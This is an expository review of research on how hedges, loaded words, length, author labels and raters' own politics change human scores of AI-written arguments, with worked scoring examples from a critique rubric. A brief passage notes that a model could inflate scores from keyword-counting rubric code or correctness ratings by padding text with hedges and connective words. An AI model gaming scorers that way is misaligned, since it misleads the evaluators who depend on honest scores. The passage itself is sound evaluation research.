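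In the puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI system picks the matching one from 24 similar pieces. The person can't see the AI's board, so she has to rely on its message. The researchers showed recorded exchanges to 210 people, who estimated the chance that the AI had picked the right piece, rated how confident it sounded and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right only about 36% of the time.

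People who saw only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and 79% of its right ones. When the message also described the chosen piece precisely, people could compare the description with the instruction, and they accepted 57% of the wrong moves and still 79% of the right ones.

Two further groups saw the same descriptions with hedges added to some of them. For one group, the researchers hedged about half of the moves they knew to be wrong and no others. For the other, they used the AI's own uncertainty, asking the model for the probability that each piece was the intended one and adding a hedge when the probabilities were spread widely enough. This uncertainty was a poor guide to errors, since 29 of the 42 hedges (69%) fell on wrong moves, compared with an error rate of about 64% across all moves.

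Each row of the table compares the same moves with and without a hedge:

| Moves that got a hedge | Accepted, no hedge | Accepted, hedge | Judged chance of being right, no hedge | Judged chance of being right, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, chosen by the researchers | 59% | 34% | 63 | 46 |
| Wrong, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% | 62 | 52 |
| Right, chosen by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% | 82 | 59 |

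The drop from 59% to 34% is statistically significant, but the drop from 57% to 41% is not. The last row covers only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report it without a significance test, so the exact size of the effect there isn't reliable. Still, the hedge seems to have lowered people's estimates whether the move was right or wrong, and they had no way to tell a useful hedge from a useless one.

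The hedges may also have affected how people judged moves without one. In the group with well-placed hedges, people accepted 37% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, compared with 51% of the same moves in the group that saw no hedges. Perhaps the hedges made them more suspicious in general. In the group with badly placed hedges, acceptance of such moves rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, perhaps because people took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. These are side results and could be noise. But a rater who scores fifty arguments in a row will get used to how often the model hedges, and this could affect how she reads the next one.

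Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" also made people less confident in answers and less willing to accept them.

In arguments, it matters whether models hedge where they are likely to be wrong. If a model uses "may" and "probably" throughout a text out of habit, the puzzle results suggest that readers will find its sound claims less credible along with its weak ones. This is a guess from a very different task, since the puzzle players couldn't see the board, while someone reading the tax argument can at least examine its reasons.

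### Which hedge, and which sentence

Psychologists studied hedges long before language models existed, often as part of a larger style of speech. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, an undated manuscript by Oba and Berger that cites work from as late as 2022, reviews this research, which goes back to the anthropologist William O'Barr. In more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony, O'Barr found that defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges, hesitations and fillers such as "uh" than judges and expert witnesses did. Researchers called this style "powerless" language.

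In later experiments, powerless language generally made a speaker less credible and less persuasive, and a 1998 meta-analysis found the same effect. But most of these experiments varied hedges, hesitations and fillers together. A witness who says "uh, I think, you know, it might have been red" may lose credibility because of the "uh". Model-written arguments contain plenty of hedges but hardly any hesitations, so the overall result is weak evidence about them.

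The few studies of hedges alone have had conflicting results. Oba and Berger cite a 2005 study in which hedges made a message less persuasive and a 2011 study in which hedges had no effect. They suspect that the studies mixed hedges that work differently. For example, the 2005 study compared a message containing six different hedges with a message containing none.

Oba and Berger compared 26 hedges, such as "may" and "I'd guess", by writing a version of the sentence "This will be a great grill" with each one. Fifteen people rated how good the grill seemed and how likely they would be to buy it. Another 21 rated how confident the speaker sounded, and three coders rated how likely each hedge made the claim seem.

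Hedges that suggested a higher likelihood, such as "probably", were more persuasive than those that suggested a lower one, such as "possibly". The difference between fairly high-likelihood and fairly low-likelihood hedges was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Hedges with "I", "me" or "my" were also more persuasive than impersonal ones, by about 0.3 points. Oba and Berger argue that people who say "it seems to me" sound more confident than people who say "it seems" because they present the claim as their own view.

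The samples are tiny, and everyone rated all 26 sentences, which would have drawn attention to the hedges. This study also had no version without a hedge, so it can rank hedges but can't show whether any of them is worse than none. It's also unclear whether "I think" would help a language model, since readers may not believe that a model commits itself to any claim.

The position of a hedge can matter too. In *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments*, Britt, Durik and colleagues (2008) distinguish statements of data from interpretations of the data, and argue that hedges on data can hinder persuasion, as can colloquial hedges on interpretations. In the tax argument, "employment in its business district fell" is data, and "the increase will not pay for the new bus service" is an interpretation. The hedged version does not hedge the data. If it had said that employment "possibly fell",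 the reader would have wondered whether the writer had checked.

Quensel and colleagues found a similar but weak pattern in IBM-ArgQ. Each hedge in the first sentence was associated with a 0.029 drop in score, while the number of hedges in the last sentence made no difference. They didn't separate data from interpretation, though, so this pattern may have a different cause.

### Why a hedge would change a score

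Researchers explain these effects in several ways. A hedge may suggest that the writer doesn't know much. It may suggest that the writer is honest about what they don't know. Or it may simply make the claim weaker, as "some firms" does, without telling the reader anything about the writer. The explanations lead to different predictions for the questions a rater might answer:

| What the hedge conveys | Is the claim, as written, true? | Do the reasons support the conclusion? | Do you trust the writer? |
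|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Less likely | Less | Less |
| Honesty | Same or more likely | Same or more | More |
| A weaker claim | More likely | Less if the hedge is on a reason, more if it is on the conclusion | Same |

The last row needs explanation. "The city should probably not raise its payroll tax" is a weaker claim than "The city should certainly not raise its payroll tax", so the same reasons support it better. Hedging one of the reasons, for example by writing "some firms", weakens the support for the conclusion.

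The puzzle experiment fits the first explanation best. Participants estimated whether the AI had picked the right piece, and that question was the same however cautiously the AI worded its message. If a hedge only made the claim weaker, their estimates should not have fallen. They evidently took the hedge as a sign that the AI was unsure, which was reasonable given how little else they knew.

The grill experiment suggests the same thing. "Might" persuades less than "probably", perhaps because the claim is weaker or because the speaker sounds less certain. The advantage of personal hedges is harder to explain by the claim itself. "It seems to me that this will be a great grill" claims no more than "it seems that this will be a great grill", and arguably less, since it describes one person's impression. Oba and Berger also found that hedges no longer had a clear effect of their own on persuasion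 after accounting for how confident the speaker seemed. That finding is suggestive at best, because it rests on only 26 sentences and separate groups of raters.

The finding about data and interpretation partly supports the third explanation, since a hedge on the data takes away evidence. But a formal hedge can weaken a claim just as much as a colloquial one, so when colloquial hedges hurt an interpretation, readers may be reacting to their impression of the writer.

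The idea that hedges help by making a writer seem honest has the least support in these experiments. Quensel and colleagues cite research on how doctors and lawyers use hedges to avoid misunderstandings and build rapport, and they suggest that this can make a speaker more credible. Their ChangeMyView result seemed to support this, but no longer did once they adjusted for length. In the study of moral verdicts, people trusted hedged explanations slightly less than neutral ones, but the difference was well within chance.

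But these experiments gave participants little chance to learn whether the AI's hedges were honest. Readers can learn that only by seeing how often a writer's hedged claims turn out to be wrong. Participants in the moral study saw a single explanation, and the puzzle participants judged recorded moves without working with the AI over time. Poelitz and colleagues also cite research in which a system's observed accuracy influenced people more than its stated confidence. Someone who has used a model for months might well interpret its "probably" differently from a crowd worker using it for the first time.

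Confident wording may also work by making people check less. That would explain why Park and colleagues found fewer reported errors but no clear change in trust. It could also explain the results of Hosking and colleagues, whose raters were supposed to look up facts but may have skipped this when a text sounded confident.

Another possibility is that raters form a general impression first and let it influence their other judgments. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this when they showed raters some answers written for a different request. The raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. An assertive tone could make a good impression that leads raters to report fewer errors.

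Researchers could tell these two explanations apart by recording what raters look up. If raters do fewer searches for assertive texts, they are checking less. If they search just as much but still report fewer errors, the general impression is the more likely cause.

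## How to score a claim that is hedged or evaluative

Raters react to hedges even without instructions, so a rating study needs rules for how a hedge should affect a score. The same rule won't work for every score, because "may" makes a claim easier to accept without changing the reasons for it.

Suppose a language model argues for a carbon tax on the grounds that it would raise the price of petrol, and that fuel sales fell in a neighbouring region that introduced one. One version of the argument concludes, "The tax will cut emissions", and another, "The tax may cut emissions." After reading either version, a rater puts the chance of a cut at 40%, so her credence in the first conclusion is 0.40. She takes "may" to mean that a cut is a real possibility, and her credence in that is 0.95. The other 0.05 is for the chance that a cut is impossible, for instance because a national cap already fixes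 total emissions.

| Question | "will cut emissions" | "may cut emissions" |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the sentence, as written, to be true? | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| How likely is the tax to cut emissions? | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| How far do the reasons raise the chance of a cut? | From 0.25 to 0.40 | From 0.25 to 0.40 |
| How much would the sentence, if true, help the case for the tax? | A lot | A little |

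Before reading the reasons, she would have put the chance of a cut at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, so the reasons doubled the odds in both versions.

The 0.95 doesn't make the hedged version a better argument for the tax. "The tax may cut emissions" could be true even if the chance of a cut were 5%, and few cities would adopt a tax for so small a chance.

The question about reasons needs careful wording, because the same reasons support a weaker conclusion better than a stronger one. To compare the reasons themselves, a researcher should name one claim, such as "the tax will cut emissions", and have raters judge the reasons in both versions against it.

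### Hedges in a critique and hedges in a position

Cooper and colleagues make similar distinctions in their rubric for critiques. Centrality is how much a position would weaken if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true, with each uncertain statement weighted by how likely the rater thinks it is to be true.

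Take the position "The city should introduce a carbon tax because it will cut emissions", and two critiques of it:

> The tax won't cut emissions, because most drivers have no other way to get to work.

> The tax may not cut emissions, because most drivers have no other way to get to work.

Cooper and colleagues tell raters to treat "X may not be true" and "X is false" as attacks on the same point, X. Both critiques attack the only reason for the tax, so both get a centrality of 1. Without this rule, a rater who read the hedged critique literally could conclude that it attacks nothing in the position, since something that may not happen can still happen.

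They also get the same strength. To score strength, the rater imagines someone who found the attacked claim compelling and estimates how far the critique should reduce that person's credence. If the point about drivers should lower it from 1 to 0.7, the strength is 0.3. The critic's confidence doesn't count, because it gives no further reason to doubt the claim.

The two critiques can get different scores for correctness. Our rater's credence is 0.80 that most drivers have no other way to get to work, 0.60 that the tax won't cut emissions and 0.98 that it may not cut them. If she gives the two statements in each critique equal weight, the confident critique gets 0.70 for correctness and the hedged one gets 0.89.

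A hedge in the position determines what a critic has to refute. In one of the rubric's examples, the position is that AI systems can remember everything and that this makes them "potentially very dangerous". The critique is that remembering everything doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and its example is a harmless agent that remembers a lot.

If the example works, the critique refutes the claim that memory makes every agent dangerous, so its strength is reasonably high. But the position was only that memory could make agents dangerous, with some low probability or in the right circumstances. One harmless agent barely weakens that position, so centrality is very low. A rater who skips over "potentially" and "necessarily" will think the critique has refuted the position.

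It's easy to make the same mistake with the hedged payroll tax argument, which includes the claim that "some firms may leave". A critic might reply that the increase won't necessarily drive firms out, because a bakery can't take its customers with it. That's true of bakeries, but it's consistent with the claim that some firms may leave.

Raters could split the memory critique's score between centrality and strength in different ways. One might think it successfully attacks an unimportant claim, and give it a centrality of 0.05 and a strength of 0.8. Another might think it attacks the whole position and fails, and give it a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.04. Both pairs multiply to 0.04. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they compare raters only on the product, which measures how far the critique refutes the position.

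### When a position states its own odds

A position can also hedge by giving two routes to its conclusion. In the rubric's example, claims X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would make Z true. For the payroll tax, X could be that firms leave, Y that the firms that stay cut jobs, and Z that employment falls. If nothing else could make employment fall, the chance of Z is

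1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75.

If a critic shows that firms won't leave, only Y remains, and the chance of Z drops to 0.50. The position has lost 0.25 of its original 0.75, so the centrality of X is

(0.75 − 0.50) / 0.75 = 1/3.

Suppose the critic only halves the chance that firms leave, from 0.50 to 0.25, so the strength is 0.5. The chance of Z is then 1 − (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.625, one sixth lower than before. This one-sixth reduction equals the centrality times the strength.

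The centrality of X would be close to 0 if the position were that job cuts are certain and departures are only an extra risk. A critique that refutes both claims has a centrality of 1.

Few writers state probabilities as numbers. If a writer says that firms "may" leave and that those that stay "may" cut jobs, the rater has to estimate both probabilities. Reading each "may" as 20% gives X a centrality of 0.44, while reading each as 80% gives it 0.17. Two raters who follow the rubric perfectly could therefore score X differently because they read "may" differently.

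### How people read "likely" and "can"

Psychologists have measured how much such readings vary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, gives words such as "likely" official meanings in its reports. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study in which 223 people in and around an American university read 13 sentences based on a 2007 IPCC report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the probability its writers meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities they thought fit the wording.

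Some participants saw only the words, though about half of these could open a table of the official meanings. Others saw a numerical range next to the word in every sentence. These are the median best estimates:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Words only | Words with a range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
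| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The medians for "likely" and "very likely" are close to the official meanings, but individual readings varied a lot. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%. Confusing sentences may partly explain the figures for the negative phrases. To get enough examples, the researchers had rewritten some sentences with double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

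Each person's estimates for a phrase were stable from one sentence to the next, but people differed widely from each other. A rater who reads "likely" as 55% will probably keep doing so, and averaging her scores over more texts won't remove the effect. This matters for any dataset that relies heavily on one person. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the critiques in the current version of its dataset. Her scores may be very consistent and still depend on how she reads "likely".

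"Can" creates a different problem, because people seem to use it differently from how they understand it. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) showed people the spread of results for a product, such as laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and had them write sentences about it. Participants typically wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it "can" last 3.5, the longest and one of the least common results. But in a further experiment, people took "can" to mean that an outcome was probable.

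There is the same gap between how people use "possible" and how they interpret it. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023), in *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, review studies in which people used "possible" for outcomes with a 5% to 10% chance, although they usually take the word to mean about 50%. In a study of sea levels, participants saw a range of forecasts and called a rise of 45 cm "possible" when it had a 10% chance. The same people later put the chance of that rise at 50%.

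This preference for extreme outcomes depends on the probability phrase. When Juanchich and colleagues let participants choose both the phrase and the outcome, only about 15% of their statements predicted an extreme outcome. Most participants predicted the most common outcome, but they still overestimated its probability.

So a rater who reads "firms can leave" may well take it as a stronger prediction than a human writer would have meant. These experiments tested "can" and "possible" rather than "could", and they don't show whether language models use such words for unlikely outcomes as people do. How raters interpret "can" may also depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. Filkukova and Teigen found that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more common than benefits that "can" happen (*Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*).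 If this carries over to policy, raters will read "the tax can cost jobs" as a firmer prediction than "the tax can pay for buses".

### Writing down the probability first

Raters can make these differences visible by recording how they read each hedge before they score anything. The instruction could be as short as this:

> Find the hedged claims that the conclusion depends on. Next to each, write the probability you think the wording expresses, then the probability you would give the claim yourself.

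Suppose two raters read "firms are likely to leave", and both put the chance of that at 60%. One takes "likely" to mean about 55% and marks the claim as accurate. The other takes it to mean about 80% and marks it as overstated. The researcher can tell from their notes that they disagree only about the meaning of "likely", whereas their scores alone would suggest that they disagree about the economy. The researcher can then choose one meaning and have both raters rescore the claim.

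A range captures the meaning of a vague word like "may" more accurately than a single number does. A rater could write "anything above 5%", much as the participants in the IPCC study gave their lowest and highest values. She only needs to do this for claims that affect the conclusion, since doing it for every claim would take longer than the scoring.

Another option is to fix the meanings in advance, for example by telling every rater to read "likely" as 70%. A table at the front of the instructions probably won't be enough. In the IPCC study, only 6% of the people who could open the official table gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those without the table. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and Wills compared four ways to present the US intelligence agencies' definitions to 924 people. They note that readers often ignore such guidelines.

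Putting numbers next to the words worked better. Budescu and colleagues report that this reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, though their separate results for the two groups who saw numbers imply about 46%. Even at 41%, many people kept their own reading of the words with the official range in front of them.

This is only indirect support for having raters write down probabilities, because participants in the study saw numbers that somebody else had chosen, whereas the raters would record their own readings. Doing so would show the researcher where the raters differ, though it wouldn't make them agree.

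### "Significant", "reasonable" and other words without a threshold

Evaluative words need the same treatment. "The tax will cause a significant fall in employment" contains no hedge, but it doesn't specify how big a fall counts as significant. Suppose two raters have the same forecast, with a 70% chance that employment falls by at least 1% and a 20% chance that it falls by at least 5%. If one rater draws the line at 1% and the other at 5%, their credences in the sentence are 0.70 and 0.20.

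Researchers also call a result "significant" when chance alone would rarely produce it, even if the effect is tiny. A model summarising a study may use the word in this sense, while the rater takes it to mean "large".

Budescu and colleagues make a similar point about the IPCC's statement that a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation was very unlikely. People may disagree about which changes are large and abrupt, as well as about what "very unlikely" means. These two kinds of vagueness can interact. Participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the "most extreme" hot and cold nights than in one about a sea-level rise of a stated height. The sentences differed in other ways too, so the vagueness of "most extreme" may not be the cause.

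A rater can deal with a missing threshold by trying a low and a high one. If she expects employment to fall by 20%, the fall is significant on any sensible reading, and she can score the claim as usual. If the answer depends on the threshold, she should write down the one she used or mark the claim as unclear. In Cooper and colleagues' rubric, raters leave a statement out of the correctness score if it is too unclear to give a credence. If the whole critique is that unclear, correctness is 0.5.

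"Reasonable" is harder to score because it can't be translated into a percentage. "The exemption for small firms is reasonable" might mean that a fair-minded person could accept the exemption, or that it is the best option available. The rater can write down which meaning she chose, but two people who choose the same meaning may still disagree about the exemption because they care about different things. For claims about what is intuitive, Cooper and colleagues have raters combine their own sense with a guess at what the average person would find intuitive. That could work for "reasonable" too, although the score would then partly be a guess about public opinion.

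Sometimes the evaluative word is the only thing in dispute. In another of the rubric's examples, the position is that only 10% of people have some property, "which isn't many", and the critique is "Actually, 10% is quite a lot." Cooper and colleagues give such a critique a low score unless it explains why 10% is a lot in that context. If the claim were about 10% of a city's bridges being unsafe, for example, a critic could explain why that's a lot by mentioning the risk to drivers. The bare statement contains nothing that could persuade someone who disagrees, though a rater who already thinks 10% is a lot may be tempted to reward it.

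### Do these rules reward vague writing?

A writer could exploit this scoring by hedging. Changing "won't" to "may not" raised the carbon tax critique's correctness score from 0.70 to 0.89 without lowering its centrality or strength scores. A model trained on such scores might learn to hedge every sentence.

Cooper and colleagues accept part of this, noting that a very bad critique can have perfect correctness if it makes only very weak claims. That is a good reason never to rank texts by correctness alone. In their rubric, raters start the overall score from the product of strength and centrality, then adjust it for errors, clarity and insight. Hedging can therefore help a critique a little by removing errors, but it can't make a weak reason strong.

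A hedged critique can still be perfectly clear, as in "The tax may not cut emissions, because most drivers have no other way to get to work." Raters score clarity separately, by asking whether they can work out exactly what the critique means after some effort. A precise critique gets 1, one with real ambiguities gets about 0.8, and one gets 0.5 if a reader can make out only its general direction.

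Other rules cover hedges that lack specifics. If the position is that a policy has some advantage, the reply that it "could have other downsides" should probably get a strength of 0. Everyone knows that policies can have downsides, and people who find the position compelling have already taken that into account. A complaint that the position ignores "nuanced complexities" counts as dead weight, the rubric's term for content that adds nothing, unless the critic says which complexities matter and why.

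These rules identify the emptiest critiques, but they work less well when a vague critique resembles a good one. Cooper and colleagues describe critiques that point towards an objection the rater already knows, leaving the rater to decide how much of it the critic actually made. They found this especially common in model-written critiques, which sometimes make a correct point and then show that the model hasn't understood it. A rater who fills in the missing steps gives the critique credit for her own reasoning. Cooper and colleagues admit that their scores don't reliably record the judgment that a critique is clearly unsatisfactory, although the clarity score comes close.

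Raters can also disagree about whether a position already accounts for an objection. One position in the dataset is that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. A critic replies that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four experts gave this critique strengths between 0.20 and 0.70, and Cooper and colleagues attribute the disagreement to whether the position had already taken that point into account. All four scored the critique's clarity at 0.97 or higher, so a separate clarity score did not help here.

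The objection is strongest for vague positions. When a position is ambiguous, the rubric has raters give most weight to the plausible reading under which the critique does worst. Suppose a critic shows that the payroll tax will reduce employment by 2% at most. That refutes "employment will fall by 5%". It refutes "there will be a significant fall" only if "significant" means more than 2%, and if a lower threshold is just as plausible, the critique should get a very low score. The second position is harder to refute and isn't penalized for being vague, because the clarity score applies only to the critique. Cooper and colleagues tried to leave out extremely unclear positions. Anyone who scores AI-written policy arguments directly won't have that filter and should give the argument its own clarity score.

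Automated scoring can make the problem worse by rewarding particular words. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns rubrics into computer programs, includes code that counts words such as "however", "despite" and "but" as signs that an argument answers objections. The code also seems to credit qualified language. As printed, it would match the "but" in "contribute". A model could raise its score on such a program by adding these words without adding any reasons.

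Human raters may not follow the rules either. In the puzzle experiment, hedges lowered people's estimates even when the AI was right, so raters may well give a claim a lower strength score because it says "may not", despite the instruction to ignore the hedge. Cooper and colleagues don't report an experiment in which separate groups scored hedged and confident versions of the same critique, which would test this.

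## Evaluative style, author labels and raters' own opinions

Loaded words, extra length, the author's supposed identity and the rater's own politics can all change an argument's score, as hedges can, even when the reasons stay the same. Each affects the ratings differently.

### Loaded and emotional wording

Calling a tax increase "reckless" expresses a judgment and usually some feeling. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of wording in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They took short, human-written arguments that each contained a known fallacy, such as attacking a person instead of a claim, and had language models make the arguments more emotional while keeping the fallacy.

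One method was to use loaded words. A circular argument about being overweight became "Being sadly overweight leads to a heartbreakingly shortened lifespan because it's tragically unhealthy." Two other methods added a sentence with a vivid image or a personal story.

The human study used 200 original arguments and 800 emotional ones. People were 5.5% less accurate, in relative terms, at spotting that an emotional argument was fallacious, so an accuracy of 80% would fall to about 76%. Their F1 score for naming the type of fallacy, a measure that counts both missed fallacies and wrong labels, fell by 14.5%. Yet people rated the emotional arguments only slightly more convincing than the originals.

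In the study of moral verdicts, confident wording similarly led people to report fewer errors but hardly changed their agreement. A researcher who collects only a convincingness score could therefore miss the effect of loaded wording. Raters who also mark errors will probably mark fewer in the loaded texts.

Some of the drop may have come from raters failing to name a fallacy that was no longer there. In a check before the human study, the models had preserved the original fallacy in only 89% of arguments. Chen and colleagues then picked the best models and methods, but this may not have eliminated the problem. Changing a word can also change the claim. In one case, people who "don't like" K-pop became people who "hate" it, and the argument called them racist either way. Hating it suggests prejudice at least a little more than not liking it does. Because all the arguments started out fallacious,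 the study doesn't show how loaded words affect the scores of sound ones.

The kind of emotion may matter too. People found arguments more convincing when they felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, but this is a correlation, and an argument may frighten someone because it has already convinced them. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of German arguments in which joy and pride went with higher convincingness and anger with lower. In another study they cite, GPT-4o added emotion to arguments or removed it. In more than half of the cases this did not change how convincing the argument was, and in the rest emotion helped more often than it hurt.

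Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first computational study of how emotional framing, fallacies and convincingness interact, so there are probably few direct tests of evaluative wording in AI-written arguments. Their study doesn't separate words like "reckless" from other emotional language, and it doesn't cover drier evaluations such as "significant" and "reasonable".

The word "reckless" could also spread the scores out without changing their mean, because opponents of the tax may like the word and supporters may resent it. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare the loaded and plain versions separately for each side.

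### Length, fluency and apparent depth

Longer texts often get better scores, as they did in the forecasting tournament. The same pattern in ratings of policy arguments wouldn't prove a bias toward length, since longer arguments may contain more reasons. It would suggest a bias if scores rose with word count among texts that give the same reasons.

Researchers often control for length instead of measuring its effect. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) compared pairs of arguments that differed in length by at most 20%. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) made every argument 75 words long. This keeps length from determining which argument rates higher, but it doesn't show how much raters would have rewarded a longer text. Length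 is harder to match when studying emotional style, because a personal story takes up space. Loaded words are easier to study because they can replace plain ones with little change in length.

Fluency probably varies less among AI-written arguments than among human-written ones, since nearly all AI-written arguments are fluent. Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, compared five ways of generating arguments, using three language models and three collections of topics. A model judge scored the results from 0 to 5. Average coherence ranged from 4.20 to 4.68, while average persuasiveness ranged from 2.28 to 4.29. These are a model's scores, so human raters might see bigger differences in coherence.

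Hu also had three people rank the five arguments for each of 30 propositions and explain their choices. They described one system's arguments as "correct but rigid" and seemed to prefer analogies and vivid narration. The model judge put more weight on complete structure and dense evidence. With only three annotators, this is weak evidence of what human readers like.

Raters don't always prefer arguments told as stories to arguments built on statistics, at least in human-written text. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* compared the two styles and found similar quality ratings on finance, education and learning. On weight loss, the story averaged 5.37 and the statistics 4.63, so testing only that topic might have led a researcher to conclude that raters prefer stories.

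Arguments that are easy to follow don't always score well either. Deans-Browne and colleagues wrote some arguments that contradicted themselves and others that relied on a famous person's endorsement. In one of the contradictory arguments, they wrote that abortion is a safe procedure that protects lives, then that it treats lives as disposable, and finally that it should stay legal. The endorsement arguments were easier to follow, but people rated them 0.66 points lower than the contradictory ones on a six-point scale. The researchers suspect that people overlooked the contradictions because the individual statements were strong. If so, a rater may give a high score to a text with plenty of good-sounding evidence without checking whether it is consistent.

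Irrelevant detail can also make an explanation look deeper than it is. Deans-Browne and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hopkins and colleagues, who found that people prefer scientific explanations that include logically irrelevant information about more basic processes. Raters might likewise give a policy argument a higher score for including a paragraph on the economics of labour mobility that a specialist would cut because it has no bearing on whether firms will leave.

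### Telling raters who wrote the text

Raters can score the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed short comments on news stories to 505 people in the United States. Each person rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments, half of them fallacious, from 1 to 5. One group read that a human had written the comments, and another read that an AI had. Two groups saw mixed labels, "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance", and the last group saw no label. Afterwards, everyone rated how much they trusted the commenter.

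| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Participants judged fallacies much less harshly when they thought a human had written the comment, alone or with AI assistance. The label "AI with human assistance" made them hardly any more lenient. They took it to mean that the ideas came from the AI and a human had refined them, whereas they took "human with AI assistance" to mean that the ideas were human and the AI had added some polish. "Human with AI assistance" was among the most misleading labels, even though it accurately described every comment in the study.

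The label made little difference to ratings of comments without a fallacy, which averaged about 3.84. The gap between comments with and without a fallacy was about half a point under the human label and about 1.3 points under the AI label. In a set of ratings, this effect would appear as unusually high scores for weak texts with a human byline, and checking only the good texts would miss it.

People in the two lenient groups also finished about three minutes sooner, spending roughly six seconds less per comment. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that these raters relied on the label and checked less. The lenient groups were just as confident as the groups with the other labels. The three model judges, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no reliable differences between labels.

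In the study by Nahar and colleagues, comments labelled as human-written scored about 0.8 points higher than those labelled as AI-written. Many experiments compare only these two labels, and with those groups alone the gap would have looked like a penalty for AI. But unlabelled comments scored slightly below the ones labelled as AI, which suggests a bonus for the human label, unless people who saw no label assumed that an AI had written the comments. The ratings are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the human label misled people more than the AI label did, because people gave higher scores to fallacious comments when they saw it.

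Other research on labels is mixed. Nahar and colleagues cite several studies of writing, news and persuasive messages in which people rated work lower if they thought AI was involved, but also studies of decision-making in which people relied on AI or even preferred it. They also cite a 2026 paper by Gallegos and colleagues, who found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. These results may conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. A reader can trust an author less because of a label, and give a lower rating, yet still be persuaded by the argument.

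Nahar's result may also depend on its setting. The comments were short and avoided heated topics, and half of them contained a fallacy, which is probably a higher share than people usually see. An expert who spends ten minutes on a philosophical critique has more information to judge it by than its author's name.

### Hiding the source

If every text in a study comes from a language model and the raters know this, the label alone can't make them favour one text over another. The label matters more when researchers compare human and AI writing. The obvious precaution is to remove the authors' names, as Hu did.

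This works only partly, because raters can guess whether an AI wrote the argument. Someone who reads a lot of chatbot output may suspect AI when an argument has three tidy paragraphs, a balanced caveat and a smooth conclusion. That guess then affects scores as an author label would. If it is wrong, raters treat a person who writes in that style as an AI, and give a model that writes less smoothly any bonus they give human authors. A preference for human authors and a dislike of that style would then produce the same scores.

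A researcher can ask raters at the end who they think wrote each text, then compare the scores that people with different guesses gave the same text. But the guess may follow from the score, since a rater who finds an argument empty may conclude that a machine wrote it. Assigning author labels at random avoids this problem, though not everyone notices or remembers them. In the experiment on fallacies, 415 of the 505 participants could name the label they had been given, and the main results held among those 415.

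Another option is to rewrite all the texts in one style. This removes some of the clues, but it may also change the arguments, as sometimes happened when models rewrote fallacies to add emotion, so someone would have to check that each text still gives the same reasons.

### Raters who already agree

Hu warns that annotators can easily confuse a persuasive argument with one they already agree with. The same confusion affects ratings of argument quality. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments on everyday political arguments, which Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann published in *Cognition*.

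In the first experiment, participants said how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the US, and then rated an argument about each. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated the good arguments higher, but whether they agreed with the conclusion mattered roughly three times as much. In the second experiment, half the participants rated the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference, so the effect of agreement didn't come just from reminding people what they thought.

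The 2024 study by Deans-Browne and colleagues shows where such a ratio comes from. It had 152 participants, who stated their beliefs on a seven-point scale and rated quality on a six-point one. Each extra step of agreement with a conclusion raised the quality rating by about 0.325 points. There are six steps from "extremely false" to "extremely true", so the largest possible effect of belief was

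6 × 0.325 = 1.95 points.

Good arguments scored 1.45 points above appeals to authority and 0.79 above self-contradictory arguments. Belief had a larger effect than quality, but this comparison sets the difference between two raters at opposite extremes of belief against a quality gap that the researchers chose. Two raters only two steps apart would differ by 0.65 points, less than either quality gap. If the bad arguments had been gibberish, quality might well have had the larger effect. The "three times as much" figure therefore describes those particular arguments and raters, and can't be applied directly to another study.

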